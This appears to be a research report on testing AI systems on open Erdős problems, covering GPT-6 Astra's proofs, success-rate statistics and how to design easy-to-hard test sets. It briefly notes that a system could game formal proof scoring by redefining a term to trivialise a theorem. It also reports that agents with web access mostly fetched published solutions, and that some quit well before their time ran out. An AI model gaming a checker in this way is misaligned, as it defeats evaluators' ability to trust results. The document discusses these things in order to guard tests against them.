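| #74 | In a 1982 paper | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | Best bound from 1934 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #1 | Posed in 1931 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | Posed in 1962 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | Many special cases proved | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

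Problem #1 is Erdős's question about sets with distinct subset sums. Problem #74 is about colouring networks so that linked points always have different colours. The question is whether a network can need infinitely many colours even if every part of it needs only a few links removed before two colours are enough. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi suspected that it could, however slowly the permitted number of removals grew with the size of the part. Astra showed, with an elementary argument, that three colours are always enough if this number grows slowly enough.

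Problem #126 concerns how many primes divide at least one of the sums formed by adding every pair from n different whole numbers. For example, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 give the sums 3, 4 and 5, whose prime divisors are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in their first joint paper that the count is at least a constant times log n. Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster than log n. Astra proved that it is at least a constant times √n, which grows much faster. This proof is also elementary and fairly short.

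Problem #548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture that a network with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points. A tree is a connected network without loops. The conjecture is easy to prove for networks with twice as many links. Fan Chung's collection of Erdős problems calls the full conjecture "one of the most tantalizing problems in extremal graph theory".

Astra's proof counts one set of objects in two ways. Arrange the n points in any order and choose a later point that is linked to the first one. If the network has m links, there are 2m ways to choose a link and decide which of its ends comes first, n − 1 positions for the other end, and (n − 2)! arrangements of the remaining points. The total is 2m(n − 1)!. Astra then showed by induction that for any tree T with k points the total is at most

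C(T) + (k − 2) · n!

where C(T) counts the cases in which the points up to the chosen one contain a copy of T that starts from the first point. If the network contains no copy of T, then C(T) = 0, so

2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2) · n!, and therefore m ≤ (k − 2)n/2

Any network with more links than this must have T inside it. Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant. People had proved many special cases over 64 years, so neglect can't explain why they missed this proof.

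Problem #571 asks whether certain limits on the number of links in a network can grow at the rate n^α for any fraction α with 1 ≤ α < 2. Astra proved that they can. Bloom considers this the most difficult of the five proofs and expects comparing it with earlier work to take some time.

### What the repeated attempts add

The human record for these problems consists of papers, partial results and an unknown number of failures. The record for Astra gives the number of completed attempts and the cost of each success. Astra's success rates also distinguish between problems, which the human solve rate could not do because it was zero for all five. In the simplest version of item response theory, a success rate of one half on #1 means that the problem's difficulty equals Astra's ability, and a rate of one third on #548 and #571 means that their difficulty is slightly higher.

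Astra's results on the 68 conjectures don't match the order of difficulty that their ages would suggest. Astra disproved #1, probably the oldest open problem that Erdős posed, in two of four attempts, but failed on 63 others, most of them younger. Short proofs can also be hard to find. Astra found the short proof of #548 in only one of three attempts, the same rate as for the much harder proof of #571.

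Finer comparisons among the five are unreliable. The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 54% to 100% for six successes in six attempts, and about 1% to 91% for one success in three. The attempts also had different budgets. With a limit of $100, only two of the six attempts on #74 would have succeeded.

Repeated attempts by one model sometimes produced different arguments. Adamczewski and Bloom believe, after a first look, that the six disproofs of #74 contain three distinct arguments and that the four proofs of #126 also contain three. The two disproofs of #1 are essentially the same. Several runs of a model can therefore count as more than one effective attempt, although they share the same training.

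Of the 63 conjectures that Astra never solved, 56 had between two and five completed attempts each. These 172 attempts average about three per conjecture, which is too few to rule out moderate difficulty. If each attempt has a one in three chance of solving a problem, three independent attempts all fail with probability (2/3)³, or 30%, so Astra would solve about 70% of such problems at least once. It solved two conjectures once in three attempts, which suggests that roughly one more of similar difficulty (2 × 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.9) remains among the failures.

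Epoch AI lists which of the 68 problems have been solved, separating its own scored runs from its other attempts and from outside work. By 29 October 2026 the list had 17 solved problems, 12 more than Astra's five, and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Astra had failed at least once on each of the 12. Only seven of the 63 problems it failed to solve had fewer than two completed attempts, so it had completed two or more on at least five of the 12. A quarter of the set was solved within about two months, but this is not a benchmark score, because the outside solvers did not keep to the $300 limit.

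### Old solutions as a control

An AI system may fail on an open problem for several reasons, including that the problem has no solution that Lean would accept. Recently solved problems avoid this uncertainty. Yao and colleagues used their large collection of problems to build a test of 200, of which 110 were resolved in 2026 and 90 are still open. They then ran seven AI agents on 50 of these problems (40 resolved and 10 still open), chosen for reliable references and variety.

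The agents worked without outside sources ("closed-book"), with a fixed set of documents, or with the live web. Two independent Lean checkers had to accept each proof. Contamination was a serious concern because AI systems had supplied the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 resolved problems. Yao and colleagues therefore excluded a problem from a model's score if a related model had produced its solution.

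In closed-book tests, the agents solved between zero and seven of the 40 resolved problems. Most of these successes were on the same three problems, which people had solved with short constructions. With access to the live web, the best agent solved 27, but the agents had nearly always fetched the published solution first. They solved no open problem without finding a published solution.

Even the best closed-book agent failed on 33 problems that people or other AI systems had solved within about the previous nine months. Its failure on a problem therefore did not show that people, or other AI systems of the same year, could not solve it. Some failures also came from incomplete attempts, because the stronger agents tended to give up on hard problems before their time ran out.

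### Comparing the success rates

An exact 95% interval shows how much a success rate could vary by chance. For nine successes in 353 attempts, the ends of the interval are the rates p₁ and p₂ for which

P(9 or more successes | p₁) = 2.5% and P(9 or fewer successes | p₂) = 2.5%

The table applies this calculation to the tests that used Lean.

| Test | Solved | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
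| Erdős statements (Tsoukalas and colleagues) | 9 of 353 | 2.5% | 1.2% to 4.8% |
| Integer sequences (Tsoukalas and colleagues) | 44 of 492 | 8.9% | 6.6% to 11.8% |
| Chosen Erdős conjectures, GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 68 | 2.9% | 0.4% to 10.2% |
| The same, each of the four other models | 0 of 68 | 0% | 0% to 5.3% |
| Resolved problems, best closed-book agent (Yao and colleagues) | 7 of 40 | 17.5% | 7.3% to 32.8% |

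The success rates on the two sets of Erdős problems are almost the same, but the sets may not be equally hard, because a stronger system on harder problems can match a weaker one on easier problems. DeepMind's agent combined Gemini 3.1 Pro with AlphaProof and could run for 3,000 episodes on statements that included easier variants. Astra is a newer model, had a fixed spending limit, and was tested on conjectures that Bloom had picked for their difficulty. Separating the effect of the system from that of the problems would require running both systems on both sets with the same budget.

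The intervals also rest on the assumption that the problems are like a random sample from a larger population. None of these sets is, so the intervals can't be used to estimate how a system would do on open problems in general.

The comparison between models on the 68 conjectures is fair, but the numbers are small. A model that solved 2.9% of such conjectures on average would have about a 13% chance of solving none of them. The repeated attempts are better evidence for Astra's lead, since it solved #74 and #126 ten times out of ten, always for less than $300, while the other four models all failed on both.

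### The missing study

None of these tests measures whether age or past attempts predict difficulty for an AI system. The run by Tsoukalas and colleagues comes closest, because one agent tried 353 statements under the same limit. Of the seven problems on which it had some success, they date one to 1970, one to 1981 and five to the years from 1992 to 1996. Younger problems may be easier, or many of the 353 statements may simply date from the 1990s. Looking up the dates of the 344 failures would take little work and would show which explanation is more likely, although nine successes are too few for a firm answer.

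A proper study would draw problems at random from a dated list. It would need old problems that few people had tried and recent ones that many had tried. Otherwise, age and attention rise together and their effects can't be separated. Before running any system, the researchers would record the year each problem was first stated, its published partial results, specialists' estimates of how many serious attempts had been made, and how many different methods those attempts had used. They would also search for existing solutions and have a specialist approve each Lean statement. Aletheia's 50 correct but meaningless answers show how much misstated problems could distort the results.

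One system would then make the same number of attempts on every problem with the same budget, and the researchers would publish every outcome. If p is the chance that the system solves a problem, they could fit the equation

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ · log(age) + β₂ · log(1 + attempts)

A negative β₂ would mean that problems with more human attempts are also harder for the system. If β₁ were close to zero, a problem's age would add little information once the number of attempts was known.

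The main obstacle is that successes are rare. Suppose the system solves 4% of lightly attempted problems and 2% of heavily attempted ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 1,140 problems in each group, more than three times the number on Bloom's whole list of open problems. If the rates were 40% and 20%, about 80 in each group would be enough. At $300 per attempt, one attempt at each of the 160 problems would cost $48,000, less than a quarter of what Epoch AI spent on its attempts with Astra.

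## Building a test set above the human ceiling from open problems

To study easy-to-hard generalization, researchers have to sort problems into easy and hard before testing a system on them. Most published studies do this with measures that work only for problems people have already solved.

### How earlier studies measured difficulty

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, defined difficulty by people's ability to label the data correctly. They used six human measures: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. A seventh measure was how readily a language model learned to predict the answer. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, easy problems took two or three reasoning steps and hard ones took six to eleven.

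They then calculated how much of the benefit of hard training data a model could get from easy data:

(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

Each term is a score on the hard test questions after training on easy data, hard data or neither. Scores of 58%, 60% and 50%, respectively, would give (58 − 50)/(60 − 50), or 80%. Hase and colleagues usually found values between 70% and 100%.

Other studies used records of human performance. In one experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained models only on chess puzzles below a chosen rating on Elo, the scale used to rank chess players. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) describes Easy2Hard-Bench, which rates contest mathematics, programming and chess problems by how well people did on them, and three other sets of questions by how well language models did.

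Human and machine difficulty don't match well. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* used the answers of thousands of models to sort each of six datasets into ten levels. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on GSM8K, but at −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Training on one level helped most on neighbouring levels, and sometimes made a model worse on distant levels than no training at all. A system trained on school mathematics may therefore fail on open problems because the gap in difficulty is too large, regardless of where the human ceiling is.

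Few of the older measures of difficulty can be applied to an open problem. Nobody can count the steps in an unknown solution. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) measures difficulty as the share of reference models that answer incorrectly, which requires a known answer. Question length can always be measured, but a hard problem such as the unit distance conjecture can be stated in one sentence. Expert ratings are the most usable of the older measures, although according to *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), they mainly reflect how hard people find a question.

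Even research aimed at tasks beyond human ability uses questions with known answers. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ways of getting truthful answers from models without reliable human labels. Their easy training data consisted of statements about which of two numbers is larger, and one of their hard test sets was GSM8K. They scored the results against correct labels, which they acknowledge nobody would have for tasks that people can't do.

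### Choosing the problems

A test designer can't prove that no one working today could solve a problem with existing methods, but can remove problems for which the evidence of this is weak.

The designer should start by confirming that each problem is open. The usual error is copying the "open" label from a list, and it is typically discovered when someone announces a solution and a reader finds an older one. When Yao and colleagues reviewed an earlier 90-problem version of their test, they found that four of its open problems had been resolved in 2026.

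A designer can also measure how often a literature search misses a solution, by trying it on problems with well-hidden solutions, such as #333 and #1043. Suppose the search finds eight out of ten of these, and 5% of the problems on a list have forgotten solutions. A problem that passes the search then has a chance of about 1% of being solved already:

0.05 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1%

The next task is to make sure each formal statement matches the intended problem. Designers often make the mistake of accepting a statement because it compiles, and the typical sign is a surprisingly quick proof. Yao and colleagues had one AI agent compare each Lean statement with its source and another look for loopholes, but a specialist should probably check the statements as well. They also ran Lean's standard automatic tactics on all 200 statements to check for trivial proofs or disproofs. If a system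 proves one of their open problems, they review the statement before claiming a discovery, because a mistake in the statement is the more likely explanation.

The designer should date a problem from the first statement of the version in the test. It is easy to use the date of a later collection or a related question by mistake. Checking the cited source can reveal this error if the source states a different problem, as with the two versions of #124. The designer should also record when someone last published work on the problem, because a question from 1975 with no later papers has a very different history from one that people were still working on last year.

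The record of serious attempts should list who tried, for how long, by which method, where they got stuck, and whether they were looking for a proof or a disproof. Counting the papers that cite the problem is a common shortcut, but it overstates the number of attempts if most of those papers mention the problem only as background. Reading a sample of them will show whether they do. Specialists need to supply the unpublished attempts.

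The designer can then group the attempts by approach to estimate how many were effectively independent. The usual error is to count every attempt separately. A series of papers with nearly the same opening argument is a sign that the count is too high.

Attempts to prove a conjecture and attempts to disprove it need separate counts. Take the earlier example of twenty independent attempts on a problem equally likely to be easy or hard, with success rates of 0.2 and 0.002, and suppose that all twenty were attempts at a proof. If the conjecture has a 95% chance of being true,

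P(failures | easy) = 0.95 × 0.0115 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.061

P(failures | hard) = 0.95 × 0.9608 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.963

The probability that the problem is hard is then 94%, compared with 99% when the direction is ignored. It falls to 66% if the conjecture has only an even chance of being true. This matters because disproofs are common, making up 181 of the 510 full resolutions (35%) in the survey by Jin and colleagues.

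Experts should rate the problems before any AI system attempts them, and the designer should seal the ratings to keep out hindsight. A systematic drop in the difficulty ratings of solved problems, but not of unsolved ones, would be a sign of hindsight. The designer could ask experts how likely a well-chosen team would be to solve each problem in three years, because these probabilities can later be compared with results. The designer could also include a few problems with unpublished human solutions. If experts rate many of these as beyond anyone now working, their ratings can't locate the human ceiling.

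The budget should specify money, time, number of attempts and what happens when a system gives up. A test that omits the rule for giving up can badly understate what a system can do. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two GPT models typically stopped within about four minutes, although they had three hours. When the researchers kept resuming the same sessions until the time ran out, the number of the 40 resolved problems solved without outside sources rose from zero to four for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from two to seven for GPT-6.1-sol. A log that shows most of the budget unused is a clear sign of this error.

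Finally, before seeing any answers, the designer needs to decide how to check them. Otherwise the designer may be tempted to accept a plausible argument and settle the standard later. This mistake shows up when independent checkers disagree about which answers count as correct.

### Three problems before their solutions

The table applies these steps to #728, #1196 and the unit distance problem, using evidence that existed before AI systems solved them. Nobody has published effective numbers of attempts for these problems, so the numbers in that row are rough guesses based on the problems' histories.

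| | #728 | #1196 | Unit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the assessment | December 2025 | March 2026 | April 2026 |
| First stated | 1975 | 1966 | 1946 |
| Intended statement | Unclear | Clear | Clear |
| Published progress | None found on the question itself | Upper bound of about 1.399, against a conjectured limit of 1 | Upper bound of about n^(4/3), from 1984 |
| Main approaches | Counting carries, on related questions | One shared first step | Attempts to improve the upper bound |
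| Effective number of attempts | 0 or 1 | 1 to 3 | Several at a proof, close to 0 at a disproof |
| Likely decision | Leave out | Doubtful | Place above the ceiling |

A careful designer would have left out #728, because its statement was vague and there was no sign of a serious attempt. Sothanaphan also lists closely related questions that mathematicians had already answered. In 1968, for example, Erdős proved that if a!·b! divides n! alone, then a + b can exceed n by at most a constant times log n, and he noted that this was the right order of growth. A specialist who knew that work and Pomerance's 2015 paper would have had reason to think existing methods might be enough to solve #728.

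A designer who counted years and papers would have placed #1196 above the human ceiling, because the problem was 60 years old, had a clear statement and had occupied a specialist for years. A designer who also compared the arguments in those papers could have noticed that they shared a first step, and lowered the effective number of attempts. The shared step is easier to see now that Alexeev and colleagues have described it, but the earlier papers were all available.

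The unit distance problem would probably have passed every step. It was famous and precisely stated, with decades of partial results, and experts would probably have rated it very hard. The disproof used existing theory and was short enough for other mathematicians to absorb quickly, so the designer would probably have been wrong to place the problem above the human ceiling.

Recording whether attempts aimed to prove or disprove the conjecture would have given some warning, since hardly anyone was known to have tried seriously to disprove it. But the same is true of many conjectures that experts believe, and a designer who excluded all of them would lose many of the best-studied problems. It is better to keep such problems and record that each might be hard, or might have an accessible counterexample that few people have looked for.

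### Scoring without an answer key

An open problem has no answer key, so a test designer can score only answers that can be checked without one. A correct guess that a conjecture is true gets no credit, because nobody can verify it and a coin toss would be right half the time.

Some problems ask for an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a matrix with a certain property. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems call for a proof of a general statement and can't be put in this form. The checks also have weaknesses. HorizonMath, a benchmark of 101 open problems, accepts a proposed formula for a constant if it agrees with a very precise numerical value, but describes such formulas as "best regarded as conjectures until proven". In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems from FrontierMath: Open Problems because their checking programs could not be trusted to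 recognise correct solutions.

Formal proof allows a much wider choice of problems. A system could still cheat by redefining a term to make the theorem trivial, so the checker that Adamczewski and Bloom used compares every definition in the statement with a trusted copy. But this kind of scoring leaves out some valuable answers. A proof that an Erdős conjecture implies a much more famous open one might satisfy a mathematician, but it would score zero.

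Experts can also grade ordinary written proofs, but this takes a lot of work. *Hard2Verify* (2025) used people with PhD-level mathematics to mark 1,860 steps in just 200 model responses. An easy-to-hard study that compares several training methods, with several attempts per problem, could easily produce thousands of proofs.

Requiring a proof also changes what the study measures. Canavan and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can be made to give the right verdict on a claim, and a model might judge an open conjecture correctly without being able to prove it. A designer could record such verdicts now and score them as people or AI systems settle the conjectures. Seventeen of Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 conjectures were settled within about two months, so some results could come soon. Those 17 are likely to be easier than the rest, though, so a high score on them would not show that the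 model's other verdicts are reliable.

### When every system scores zero

A set of problems that no system can solve can't show whether one training method is better than another. Four of the five models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested scored zero, so the test could not rank those four against each other.

The formula used by Hase and colleagues gives 0/0 if a model scores zero after every kind of training. Even when some scores are above zero, the formula cannot be computed for open problems, because its "Hard" term requires training data of the same difficulty with correct solutions, which nobody has for problems beyond human reach. The designer can report only the difference in score between a model trained on easy problems and the same model without that training.

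Zero scores also make problems harder to sort by difficulty. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) sampled 12 solutions per problem from a model and excluded problems where all 12 were wrong, or all 12 right, because they gave no information about relative difficulty. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, kept its hardest tasks but had to use tie-breaking to separate two groups of document tasks, because the model used to sort them had scored zero. When the researchers tested another model in four software setups, it scored higher on the supposedly harder group in one of them. Groups separated by scores above zero always stayed in order.

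A small number of successes may not be enough either. Suppose two versions of a model attempt the same problems, and one solves k problems that the other does not, with no successes the other way round. If the versions are equally good, the chance of such a one-sided result in either direction is

2 × (1/2)^k

For k = 2 this is 50%, so two successes against none is little evidence of a difference. For k = 5 it is 6.25%, and for k = 6 it is 3.1%, so the better version needs at least six such successes to pass the usual 5% threshold. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the expected cost of one success at about $10,000. Six would cost about $60,000, not counting the other version's attempts.

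The designer can reduce this risk by including problems of intermediate difficulty and running a small pilot on separate problems. Removing every problem that the systems fail in the pilot would be a mistake, because it would leave only problems they can already solve and might remove all of those above the human ceiling. A mixed set can show some differences between training methods while keeping the problems that the systems cannot yet solve.

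### Solutions that reach the training data

Once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training, so solving the problem no longer shows that a model could have found the solution itself. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest removing problems solved before a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, and comparing all models on the rest.

Excluding conjectures solved before a model's training cutoff protects a newer model's score from contamination but creates a bias against older models. Of the 68 conjectures, 17 had been solved by 29 October 2026, so a model with a later cutoff would be tested on the other 51. GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68, but all five are among the 17, so it scores zero on the remaining 51. A new model that solves one of those 51 will appear better than Astra even if the two are equally capable. An easy-to-hard study can avoid this bias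 by comparing versions of one model that have the same cutoff and differ only in their later training.

The set also shrinks quickly. If people and AI systems kept solving a quarter of the remaining conjectures every two months, only about 12 of the 68 would be left after a year. The rate will probably fall as the easier ones are solved, but a designer should still run every version at about the same time and record the date.

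Solutions can also leak through the test materials. Yao and colleagues had to rewrite the comments in 47 of their Lean files because the comments hinted at the answer. Live web access is a worse source of leaks. On Erdős problem #152, their agents succeeded in none of 28 attempts without web access and in 11 of 14 with it.

### Still-open and recently solved problems

Test designers can use problems solved after a model's training cutoff instead of open problems. The model can't have learned the solutions in training, but the designers know that solutions exist.

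| | Still open | Solved after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| A solution exists | Unknown | Yes |
| Errors in the formal statement | Found only by review | Often found by comparison with the solution |
| Above the human ceiling | Possibly | Not if a person solved it; possibly if only AI has |
| Failure of the system | May mean that no proof exists | Means that the system missed a solution |
| Main threat | Somebody publishes a solution | The system finds the solution online, or a related model produced it |

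AI systems produced the solutions to 27 of the 40 resolved problems that Yao and colleagues used in their tests. These 27 problems may be above the human ceiling, but an AI solution doesn't show that people could not have found one, as the unit distance problem illustrates. Choosing problems because AI solved them also favours the kinds that AI systems are good at.

Yao and colleagues excluded problems that related models had solved and those with solutions from before the training cutoff. For models with a cutoff of 30 June 2026, this left 15 of the 40 problems for OpenAI's models, 30 for Anthropic's and 32 for those from developers with no solutions in the set. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with a September cutoff, had only five. Such small numbers make it hard to compare training methods even when scores are above zero.

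The most informative design would train the system on easy problems with reliable labels, then test it on four groups: harder problems people solved before the cutoff, problems people solved after it, problems only another developer's AI has solved, and problems still open. Each group should cover a range of expert difficulty ratings so that the designer can compare equally rated problems across groups. If scores fall steadily as the ratings rise and, at the same rating, are no lower for problems without a human solution, the difficulty gap explains the results and the human ceiling has no visible effect. If scores for those problems are much lower, the ceiling could be the cause, but so could unsolvable problems or mistaken ratings.
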